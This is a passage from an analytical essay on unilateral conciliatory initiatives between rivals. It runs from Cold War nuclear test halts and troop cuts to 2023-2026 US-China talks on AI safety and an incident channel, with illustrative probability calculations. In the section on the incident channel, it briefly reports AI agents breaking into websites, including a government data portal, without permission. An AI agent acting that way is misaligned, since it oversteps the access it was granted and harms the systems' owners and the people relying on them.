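The most common alternative explanation is fear after the Cuban missile crisis, which Goodby says people generally consider the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a test ban. Both leaders had seen events nearly slip out of their control. But a hostile government would also want to survive, so fear of nuclear war does not show that a government is benign. The Soviet interest was also not wholly new. Moscow had offered its version of a limited ban about seven weeks before the crisis began, and Clemens and Griffiths find no immediate or dramatic change in its formal positions afterward.

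China gave Khrushchev another motive. By 1963 the two communist powers were quarreling openly over whether peaceful coexistence with the West was possible or desirable. Chinese delegates arrived in Moscow for talks on July 5 and were still there when the Western negotiators arrived ten days later. Wenger and Suri argue that the treaty served a shared interest in keeping both China and West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. A rival may cooperate with one opponent because it is worried about another, and American observers should have considered this when they interpreted Khrushchev's friendliness. At the time, however, Thompson thought Khrushchev would be too preoccupied with China to negotiate seriously about tests.

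Both sides had also tested heavily in the previous two years. If each had learned most of what it needed, a halt was convenient for both. Kaysen's assessment supports this for the United States. The Soviet case is less clear, because Thompson believed in April that Khrushchev had probably approved another round of tests. If Thompson was right, Khrushchev gave up tests he had planned, and his restraint is stronger evidence of his intentions than it would be if he had planned none.

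Ordinary negotiation explains much of the rest. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had drafted the limited treaty in the summer of 1962, so the negotiators were able to finish it in ten days. Wenger and Suri describe a larger bargain behind the treaty. Khrushchev accepted the division of Germany and stopped threatening the Western presence in Berlin, and Kennedy confirmed that West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. Each government got something it wanted without having to trust the other very much.

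These explanations could all be true, and the speech could also have played some role. Khrushchev seems to have been sincerely impressed by it, and it may have helped him defend the treaty against opponents at home. But to show that the speech caused the treaty, an advocate of GRIT would need evidence that Khrushchev would otherwise have refused a limited ban in July. On June 7, three days before Kennedy spoke, the Soviet magazine *New Times* had already drawn attention to American support for such a ban.

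### The tests move underground

Stone thought the treaty was a delusion. The number of American tests rose after it, because the treaty still allowed underground testing. In April 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's press officer told Stone that the United States had carried out 98 tests in the eighteen years before the treaty and 210 in the seven years since. These figures covered only announced tests, and researchers in Stockholm thought the true numbers might be up to twice as high. Underground tests also helped perfect missiles that could carry several warheads, each with its own target.

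He blamed the bargain Kennedy had made at home. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, better means of detecting violations, and readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it. McNamara told the Senate that the United States planned to increase its force from more than 500 missiles to over 1,700 by 1966. In early 1963, a London institute had estimated that the Soviet Union had at least 75 intercontinental missiles. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, expected the military budget to rise because of the treaty.

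Stone overstates parts of his case. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the United States and the Soviet Union, which had been putting radioactive strontium into milk, and this was a benefit even if the arms race continued. His claim that disappointment over the treaty ensured Khrushchev's fall from power is a guess, as he largely admits. But he is right that the treaty did little to restrain the American arsenal. The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests protected the United States against Soviet cheating by making the treaty easier to reverse, but it also signaled to Moscow that the United States was preparing for the treaty to fail.

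His criticism implies that if the treaty favored the United States as much as McNamara said, signing it was a weak sign of American restraint and a stronger sign of Soviet restraint. Kennedy's conciliatory speech reached Soviet leaders in June, and in August they could learn from the Senate testimony that the United States intended to triple its missile force.

### How far Kennedy followed Osgood

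Bunn says that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book and drew on his ideas, but the evidence is weak. Bidgood found the book listed in two boxes in the guide to Kennedy's papers, sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, according to one entry. The listing does not show that Kennedy read it. Osgood did not join an advisory board of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1964, the year after the initiative. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, first heard of GRIT not long before 1987 and said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech.

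Other people have better claims to the main ideas. Foster and Kaysen had worked on the halt in atmospheric tests months earlier. Relying on the memoir of Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Stone reports that Kennedy particularly valued a letter from the antinuclear campaigner Norman Cousins. Cousins suggested that a peaceful statement before a meeting of the Soviet party's Central Committee might at least make new attacks on American policy sound hollow. That is a reason to make such a speech even if one expects the other government to be hostile.

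Whether or not Kennedy had read Osgood, he followed Osgood's method in some respects. He announced a new attitude in public, took a step that was noticeable but safe, and insisted that the country could relax tensions "without relaxing our guard." But he made his pledge conditional on one specific form of restraint, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to Osgood's open invitation. His staff had also consulted Moscow informally before the speech, so it was less of a surprise than Osgood would have liked, and Kennedy was already negotiating a treaty.

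Kennedy had not planned a series of steps that would grow as the Soviet Union reciprocated. The Soviets also responded quickly, so he never had to continue for long without an answer. The events of 1963 therefore suggest that a conciliatory opening can help two governments conclude an agreement that both already want. They do not test Osgood's more distinctive claim that persistence can win over a rival that at first refuses to respond.

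### What Washington could infer by late 1963

By the end of the year American officials could be fairly confident that Khrushchev wanted to avoid nuclear war, would accept an agreement that left the United States ahead in some respects, and could get it past his own military and party. Few of them had expected as much. CIA director John McCone had believed that Moscow would reject a limited test ban.

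But a surprising response does not necessarily reveal whether a rival is benign or hostile. McCone's error shows that he misjudged how much a limited ban suited Moscow. Fear of war, rivalry with China and the cost of the arms race would have pushed either kind of government towards a ban. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under Kennedy, later wrote that the pressures behind the test ban were the same ones that had led the Soviets to put missiles in Cuba. If so, the same Soviet aims produced both a reckless act and a conciliatory one within a year.

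Invented figures can illustrate how far trust should have moved. Suppose an official began with his trust, *t*, at one-third, and thought that a benign Soviet government would have signed the treaty 90 percent of the time and a hostile one 60 percent. The signature should have raised *t* to 43 percent, a real increase but well short of the two-thirds that a risky next step required in the earlier example.

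The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles until, by the end of the decade, it had roughly as many as the United States. The build-up is weak evidence that Khrushchev had been feigning friendliness when he signed the treaty. A benign government that was far behind and had heard McNamara's plans would probably have built more missiles too. If a benign government would have done so 80 percent of the time and a hostile one 95 percent, the build-up should have lowered the official's trust only from 43 to 39 percent. Khrushchev also lost power in October 1964, so much of the build-up reflects his successors' choices.

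The build-up does show that the Soviet responses of 1963 were a poor guide to what Moscow would do on the larger question of missile numbers. In January 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the missiles and bombers that carried nuclear weapons, and Moscow rejected it. Since a freeze would have preserved a large American lead, a benign Soviet government had almost as much reason to reject it as a hostile one. An offer to stop at equal numbers would have tested Soviet aims much better, but Washington would have had to give up a superiority that its allies and generals wanted to keep.

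## Other initiatives, answered and unanswered

The Soviet Union, which already wanted a treaty, responded quickly to Kennedy's 1963 initiative. Other initiatives went less smoothly. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the United States eventually did the same, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. When the Soviet Union stopped again in 1985, the United States kept testing.

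### The moratorium of 1958–61

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet government announced that it was ending its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to end theirs. Osgood would propose this kind of step two years later, but the Soviets gave up very little by taking it. They had just finished an unusually intense series of tests, the United States was about to begin one, and they reserved the right to resume if the Americans went ahead with theirs. President Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that the promise was in bold headlines and the exception in small type.

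Eisenhower went ahead with the American test series and enlarged it in case he decided to stop afterward. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the research organization CNA, traces the argument inside Eisenhower's government over a halt. The Pentagon thought a halt would hurt the United States militarily. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it would help, because the United States was ahead and would stay there. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, worried more that foreigners saw America as militaristic while it insisted on testing. In August Eisenhower announced a halt to testing from October 31.

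Both sides then hurried to test before the halt. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on November 1 and 3, after the halt was due to start. Eisenhower chose to overlook the last two. He still hoped the Soviets would stop, and he thought the rush had involved "more testing than thinking."

The halt lasted almost three years, but the two governments never agreed on how to check it. In January 1959 Killian reported that underground explosions of up to about 20 kilotons might escape detection. Experts had previously put the limit at 5 kilotons. The United States therefore wanted many more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. By February Douglas Dillon of the State Department was telling colleagues that propaganda had become the main concern, and that the United States would aim to avoid blame when the talks failed. When Eisenhower's formal commitment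 expired at the end of the year, he declared the United States free to test but did not resume testing.

In April 1961 American intelligence agencies thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union had been secretly testing nuclear weapons, because Moscow probably believed that exposure would be too politically damaging to risk any test. On August 30 Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it did. The agencies may well have been right about the previous three years, but they mistakenly treated the political damage from being caught as equal to the damage from openly resuming tests, which Moscow proved willing to accept.

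Kennedy concluded that the Soviets had used the halt to deceive the West. The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) gives the text of his March 2, 1962, address, in which he said that Moscow had secretly prepared for many months before conducting more than 40 tests. A mimic would do this, but so might a government that expected the other side to resume first, and Moscow had some reason to expect that. Two days after the 1960 election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission publicly called for underground testing to resume soon. After meeting Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. In July McNamara recommended preparing to test.

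The collapse is therefore fairly good evidence that Moscow was willing to exploit a lull in 1961, but much weaker evidence that it had planned to do so in 1958. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviets proposed a halt at all, since it would have preserved the American lead. They may have expected Eisenhower to refuse.

The United States did lose serious ground because of the halt, but it had time to respond. By Kennedy's figures, the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests of weapons of one megaton or more before the autumn of 1961, compared with 20 by the United States. It carried out 14 more that autumn, which put it well ahead in this category. Kennedy said the new tests did not in themselves give Moscow nuclear superiority, but he feared that another series might if the West stood still.

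### Could the laboratories wait?

Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected the suggestion that the United States try another one while staying constantly ready to test, which his government had examined and found "impossible of execution." He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists concentrating on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories ready for years in case another country broke an agreement.

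Events after the Soviet tests mostly support him. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but historians McDonnell cites consider that series of little scientific value because the laboratories assembled it at short notice without good instruments. American atmospheric tests began only in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test. Some of that delay was political, since Kennedy waited until November to announce that preparations had begun. Even so, undoing the moratorium's effects took months, although Kennedy could legally end it in a day.

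*The Outlook at Geneva*, an unsigned student newspaper editorial from the same month, took the opposite view. It argued that inspectors can detect a violation but can't punish one, and that a country will see little to gain by cheating if its rival can resume testing at once. It therefore considered readiness to test the best way to enforce a ban. The editorial named Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi among the physicists who did not think the nature of their research excused scientists from standing by.

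Within a year Kennedy was claiming something close to this readiness. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, issued in January 1963 while talks were under way, he said the country remained able to resume its program "at any time." Holding back tests for a few weeks in the middle of an active program is much easier than keeping idle laboratories ready for years. But by that summer he had promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests, again without inspectors, and had assured his generals that the country would stay prepared.

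He could do this because the new restraint covered only part of the work. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside Soviet territory, so he had less need of inspectors. Underground testing continued, so the weapons scientists still had work. This makes a partial halt easier to reverse than a complete one, although it also restrains less. A government that wants to be able to restart a program should probably ask which related work would keep its people and equipment together during a halt.

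### Gorbachev's two openings

A few months after he became Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused. It said that Moscow had just completed a busy round of tests, that the United States needed to test its own weapons, and that neither side could adequately verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before resuming in February 1987, after further American tests.

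Few leaders have followed Osgood's advice to persist without an answer for this long. In 1986 Gorbachev also let American scientists from a private organization set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This was better evidence of his intentions than the testing halt, because a government that hoped to cheat would have been reluctant to allow it.

American officials who dismissed Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing as propaganda could point to 1958, when Moscow had also stopped just after a burst of testing. They were right that the halt was weak evidence, but they turned out to be too pessimistic about Gorbachev. Soviet officials could have made the same mistake about Washington if they had judged it by its refusal to stop testing. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing for its own reasons, but ten months after the Soviet halt ended, it signed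 a treaty to eliminate both countries' intermediate-range missiles.

Gorbachev's second initiative was much larger. On December 7, 1988, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, roughly a tenth of the total, and 10,000 tanks within two years. The cuts included six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He did not make them conditional on anything the West did. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd reads them as costly signals.

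The choice of units makes this reading persuasive. The Soviet Union would have needed tank divisions near the border between the two alliances for a surprise attack on Western Europe, so a government planning one would have missed them far more than a government worried about its own defense. The West could also watch them leave. The test moratorium had neither advantage to the same degree, since a hostile government that had just finished testing could stop for a while without losing much.

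The obvious alternative explanation is that the Soviet economy was in trouble, and a hostile government might have cut its army to recover and compete again later. The cuts alone could not rule this out, and the incoming Bush administration reviewed its policy for several months before proposing deep mutual reductions in May 1989. Stronger evidence came that autumn, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks. A government that planned to compete again would hardly have given up the territory it wanted to defend or advance from.

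Scholars still disagree about how much the unilateral steps contributed to the agreements that followed. Richard Bitzinger asked in the title of a 1994 article whether arms control had succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions "or in Spite of Them." The cuts are evidence of what Gorbachev wanted in either case. They were informative partly because they were large, which fits the laboratory finding that cooperation is better evidence when the stakes are higher. Gorbachev could risk them because he kept a nuclear deterrent that nobody was likely to challenge.

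### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. According to Bunn, the United States withdrew its tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield) from around the world, except for a small force in Europe, and destroyed most of them. It also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and took its strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Bunn calls the result the fastest nuclear reductions in history. By comparison, the treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

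Bush gave up weapons that his armed forces had less and less use for. Many of the nuclear artillery shells in Europe would have landed in Germany, which was now united and allied with the United States. The Soviet Union was falling apart with thousands of small warheads spread across its republics, and Bush wanted them under central control. The United States stood to gain from the initiative if Moscow responded and would have lost little if it didn't. That made it a good low-regret choice, but it was a weak test of Soviet intentions because even a hostile government in Moscow would have wanted to keep its warheads out of other people's hands.

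Neither government declared how many weapons it had at the start, and neither verified what the other did. In the 2000s American officials began to complain that Russia had not eliminated all the weapons it had promised to, particularly those of its ground forces. Russian officials answered that the promises were gestures of goodwill with no legal force, and that Russia had largely carried them out anyway. With no agreed starting figure and no inspectors, neither side could prove its case. Russia certainly made large cuts, but nobody outside its government can say exactly how large. It also kept a tactical arsenal that worried its neighbors again once relations worsened.

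If Bush had insisted on full verification, he might have lost the speed that made the initiative useful, because he couldn't know how long Gorbachev would stay in power. Gorbachev lasted less than three more months. Exchanging figures on existing stocks would have taken less time and given later officials something to compare. Even that might have been too much to ask, since both militaries guarded such numbers closely.

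### A pledge about satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from the ground, a direct-ascent test that left more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department's claim that the commitment was "verifiable and attributable by many parties." The claim is plausible, because a missile launch followed by a cloud of debris is hard to hide.

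Washington gave up little by making the pledge. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025), the Department of Defense strongly supported it, partly because debris endangers American satellites as well as everyone else's. The pledge still allows the United States to develop such missiles and to use them in a war. The foundation, which promotes the peaceful use of space, thinks they would have limited military value anyway, since everyone would know who had fired them and the debris would hamper the attacker too.

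Canada made the same pledge within weeks. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi 2023) put the total at 37 states by October 2023. By January 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted 37 besides the United States, so at most one more had joined in fifteen months. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These three are the only countries besides the United States that have carried out such tests, and as of October 2023 none of them supported the pledge.

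Sooi interviewed diplomats from both sides of the vote, including Chinese and Russian representatives. Opponents said that a legally binding treaty should come first, that the resolution was too narrow, and that its tone was moralizing. Sooi also found that geopolitics sometimes mattered more than the resolution's content. This makes the refusals hard to interpret. If the missiles have little military value and the pledge permits their development, even a hostile government could have joined without giving up much. Russia and China may have cared more about not following an American lead, or about protecting their preferred treaty, than about keeping a weapon.

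The competition has meanwhile moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) reported in October that the secretary of the Air Force had confirmed that the United States had weapons in orbit, without saying what they were. Later that month, China tested a space weapon. The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) reported that the weapon may have been designed to hit satellites with a projectile, that China had launched it into orbit months earlier, and that the test left no debris. China could have carried out this test without breaking the pledge, even if it had joined.

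CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry repeating its support for a binding treaty, and President Trump saying that the United States was "also testing a lot of things in space." Washington does not appear to have withdrawn its pledge, but only American policy keeps it in force. The pledge is still worth keeping because it prevents debris. It has revealed very little about Russian or Chinese intentions, and its narrow scope allowed all three governments to compete by other means, much as the 1963 test ban allowed underground tests.

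### Reciprocity in the daily record

These cases are few and unusual, but event data let researchers study more ordinary dealings between governments. To build these datasets, researchers record from news reports what each government did to another and score each act from hostile to cooperative. *Three-Way Street* (1990), by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, uses several such datasets to examine relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades of the Cold War.

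There are six sets of scores because each of the three countries acts toward the other two. Goldstein and Freeman used a statistical method called vector autoregression, which estimates how each set of scores depends on its own recent past and on the recent past of the other five. The method can help distinguish whether Soviet conduct toward the United States stayed friendly because Moscow was responding to friendly American acts or because it was repeating what it had done the month before. It also allows for the third country's influence, since trouble with China might lead Moscow to approach Washington. Goldstein and Freeman found evidence of both reciprocity and a good deal of inertia.

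That combination favors sustained initiatives over single gestures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's friendliness in any month equals 80 percent of last month's level plus 10 percent of the initiator's current friendliness. A gesture worth 10 points that lasts one month raises the rival's score by 1 point, which fades to about 0.4 four months later. If the initiator keeps it up for a year, the rival's score rises by about 4.7. When scores normally vary by 2 points, nobody would notice the 1-point rise, so an initiator who gave up after a month would conclude that the rival had ignored it. Most observers would notice the rise after a year.

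Reciprocity in event data is still not evidence of benign intentions, because a rival that only pretends to be benign also reciprocates. The scores mostly reflect ordinary diplomacy, such as visits, protests and trade deals, where neither side has much to lose. They also depend on what newspapers chose to report. Two governments can become friendlier at the same time because both are reacting to something else rather than to each other. But the data do include overtures that failed, which histories of successful initiatives tend to leave out.

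### What the answered cases have in common

| Initiative | Cost to the initiator | Response | Inference at the time | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Little at first | A matching halt after seven months | A treaty might be possible | Moscow resumed in 1961 |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Eighteen months of tests | None in kind | Mostly propaganda | Too pessimistic about Gorbachev |
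| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | About a tenth of the armed forces | Western proposals for mutual cuts, after some delay | Soviet aims might have changed | Moscow let its allies go in 1989 |
| American nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Little | Similar promises within eight days | Moscow would secure and cut its warheads | Large cuts, unverified and later disputed |
| American satellite pledge, 2022 | Little | Dozens of other states joined, but not Russia or China | Unclear | Rivalry moved to weapons in orbit |

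The initiatives that got quick answers resemble one another. Kennedy spoke eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Bush acted just after the coup in Moscow, so in each case both governments had recently been frightened. The leaders on both sides could order the steps without waiting for a legislature, and each side could see at least some of what the other did.

The unanswered initiatives had much the same features as the answered ones. Gorbachev's test halt began less than two years after the war scare of late 1983, and the Chernobyl disaster occurred in the middle of it. He had the power to order the halt, and seismographs around the world could detect all but the smallest Soviet tests. The satellite pledge came five months after an alarming Russian test, needed only a presidential decision and concerned something easy to observe. A scare, a leader with the power to act and a visible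 step may all help, but they don't explain why some initiatives were answered and others weren't.

What a country had to give up better explains whether it answered. The Soviet Union had no urgent atmospheric tests to make when it joined the 1963 treaty, and in 1991 it had its own reasons to pull back its warheads. In 1985 the United States would have had to give up tests it wanted. McDonnell similarly finds in his own cases that rivals are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to fall behind the other, when officials think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. The satellite pledge is an exception, since Russia and China would have given up little by joining.

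If rivals mostly answer initiatives when doing so requires little sacrifice, the answered initiatives also reveal the least about them. The most informative step in the table, the Soviet troop cut, was an initiative rather than a response to one. A government trying to understand its rival may therefore learn more from what the rival offers unprompted than from how it responds to a carefully limited invitation.

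The larger problem is how commentators decide which cases count as GRIT. Bidgood and Bunn both cite Kennedy's and Bush's initiatives as examples, but neither president announced that he was applying Osgood's strategy. Commentators recognized the pattern after tensions had fallen, and they had little reason to look for it in cases where tensions had not fallen.

Selection of this kind can make a useless strategy look reliable. Suppose governments took 50 small conciliatory steps during the Cold War, and relations improved soon after 10 of them. If historians call only those 10 GRIT, then GRIT will seem never to have failed, though its success rate was 20 percent. If relations also improved in 20 percent of comparable periods when nobody took a step, the steps accomplished nothing. The bias can also run the other way, because people remember a dramatic betrayal like that of 1961 and forget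 restraint that quietly continued.

McDonnell guards against this by choosing one failure, one success and one mixed case. The failure is Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, under which each superpower would have let the other fly over its territory to check for preparations for war. Moscow rejected it within two weeks. But the proposal required Soviet consent, so it was an offer to negotiate rather than a unilateral step. Three cases are also too few to estimate how often such initiatives work.

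A better study would begin with a rule for choosing cases regardless of their results, such as including every unilateral limit on weapons that either superpower publicly announced between 1945 and 1991. It would also fix in advance how long to wait before judging each one. The 1958 moratorium would have counted as a success after two years but a failure after three.

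## What United States-China steps on AI have revealed so far

The American and Chinese governments have approached each other over AI only a handful of times, so the failures can be counted along with the successes. Most of the successes were statements that required neither side to give up anything. They show that the two governments can agree, but they are weak evidence of good intentions because a hostile government would have agreed to nearly all of the same things.

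### The talks in Switzerland

When President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May to begin work on it. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls on advanced chips sold to China.

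This account may be one-sided, since the only participant the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. Even if it is accurate, it is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of its intentions. China gave up almost nothing by coming to Geneva, and any government short of chips would have complained about export controls, whatever it wanted the chips for.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the same newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Some of this may be reactive devaluation, but Beijing also has good reason to be suspicious, because the United States is ahead and freezing both countries where they are would preserve its lead. Moscow had the same reason to reject the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964.

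If Sullivan is right, a Chinese refusal is weak evidence of hostility. In an invented example, a benign Chinese government would accept an American proposal for limits 30 percent of the time, and a hostile government would accept it 20 percent of the time. An official who starts out thinking there is a one-third chance that the government is benign should lower that estimate only to about 30 percent after a refusal. An acceptance is less likely but more informative, and should raise the estimate to about 43 percent.

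Sullivan also thinks Chinese leaders are less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He believes this is why warnings about loss of control seemed abstract to them. Remler doubts it. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and some leaders of China's top laboratories have admitted that a shortage of computing power may keep them from ever catching up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says people in the American AI industry worry that China's talk of practical applications conceals a secret AGI program.

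This disagreement affects how much Beijing's response to an initiative reveals about its intentions, since leaders who do not expect AGI to give them a decisive lead have less reason to fake cooperation. But a hostile government that wants such a lead and is behind has a reason to cooperate, because talks might slow its rival down. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind the United States and wins concessions as a result.

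### A promise about nuclear weapons

In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A government could keep the promise and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

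This agreement began with a step that resembled those Osgood proposed. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed unilaterally to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. China joined the statement in Peru six months later.

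Washington and Xi both gave up almost nothing in the agreement, because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Even a hostile Chinese government would want just as much control over its own weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. Sullivan claimed only that the agreement was "a breaking of the seal", meaning that it showed the two governments could do something together on AI.

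China took about two years to match a commitment that would have suited it from the start. Governments often leave proposals they could easily accept unanswered because no senior official has time for them, or because they dislike the country proposing them. An American official who took China's silence in 2023 as unwillingness to make this commitment would have been wrong.

### Contacts after Mythos

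Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. This changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both governments led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the White House wanted to open a conversation but had not decided what form a channel would take.

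Both governments had good reason to fear a model that could attack banks and government databases. But a government can fear for its own country and still be hostile toward another, as in the Cuban missile crisis. The White House was meanwhile accusing Chinese actors of large campaigns to distill American models (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one), though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns.

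The May summit seems to have produced at least a general understanding. In July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' important consensus on AI, according to Sina's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the next talks, in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss safety, while the Chinese wanted to discuss chips. Trade negotiators can discuss both, which makes agreement easier. But if Beijing then cooperates on safety, Washington will find it harder to tell whether Beijing cares about safety or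 hopes for better terms on chips.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed at the September summit to a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly the same terms. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the main difference was the name for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both leaders had agreed to use it, while China's Foreign Ministry kept writing "AI". When a reporter asked about this, the ministry replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to Sina's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

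The channel's usefulness depends on details that the agreement left out. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

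A working communication channel could be valuable whatever either side wants. OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents broke into websites without permission, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

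But a hostile government would also want to avoid an accidental war, so agreeing to a channel is weak evidence of good intentions, about as weak as agreeing to the hotline was in 1963. If a benign government would agree 95 percent of the time and a hostile one 90 percent, Chinese agreement should raise the estimated probability that Beijing is benign from 33 to about 35 percent. Beijing would reveal more by using the channel, for example by promptly reporting an embarrassing accident at one of its own laboratories. Such a report would give the United States useful information, and a hostile government would be more tempted to stay silent.

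### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of these plans. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Citing Reuters, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported on November 16 that the channel was not yet operational and that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

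Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a new agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower category, which leaves the agreement's scope unclear. A rule about any decision might require a person to approve each target that a drone selects, while a rule about major actions might require only that a general approve the operation.

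No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese text is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of weapons or armies. Trump said that he and Xi both favored safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

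A precise version of this promise could be a costly signal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. It would lose some of that speed if it had to wait for a person at each step, and a government planning a surprise attack would presumably be less willing to accept that loss than one that was not. The promise as Bessent describes it would not require the military to give up any speed, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

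It is unclear whether the formal November round of the dialogue took place. The White House had promised the next exchange by November, and China's Foreign Ministry had said it would take place in November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the dialogue seems to have been a separate event. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue for November 27 and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published three days before that date, still described the round as planned for that month. Neither government is known to have announced a result. If the round was delayed, that would not reveal much about either side, because the officials responsible for it were also dealing with a dispute over chips.

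### The chips that China hardly bought

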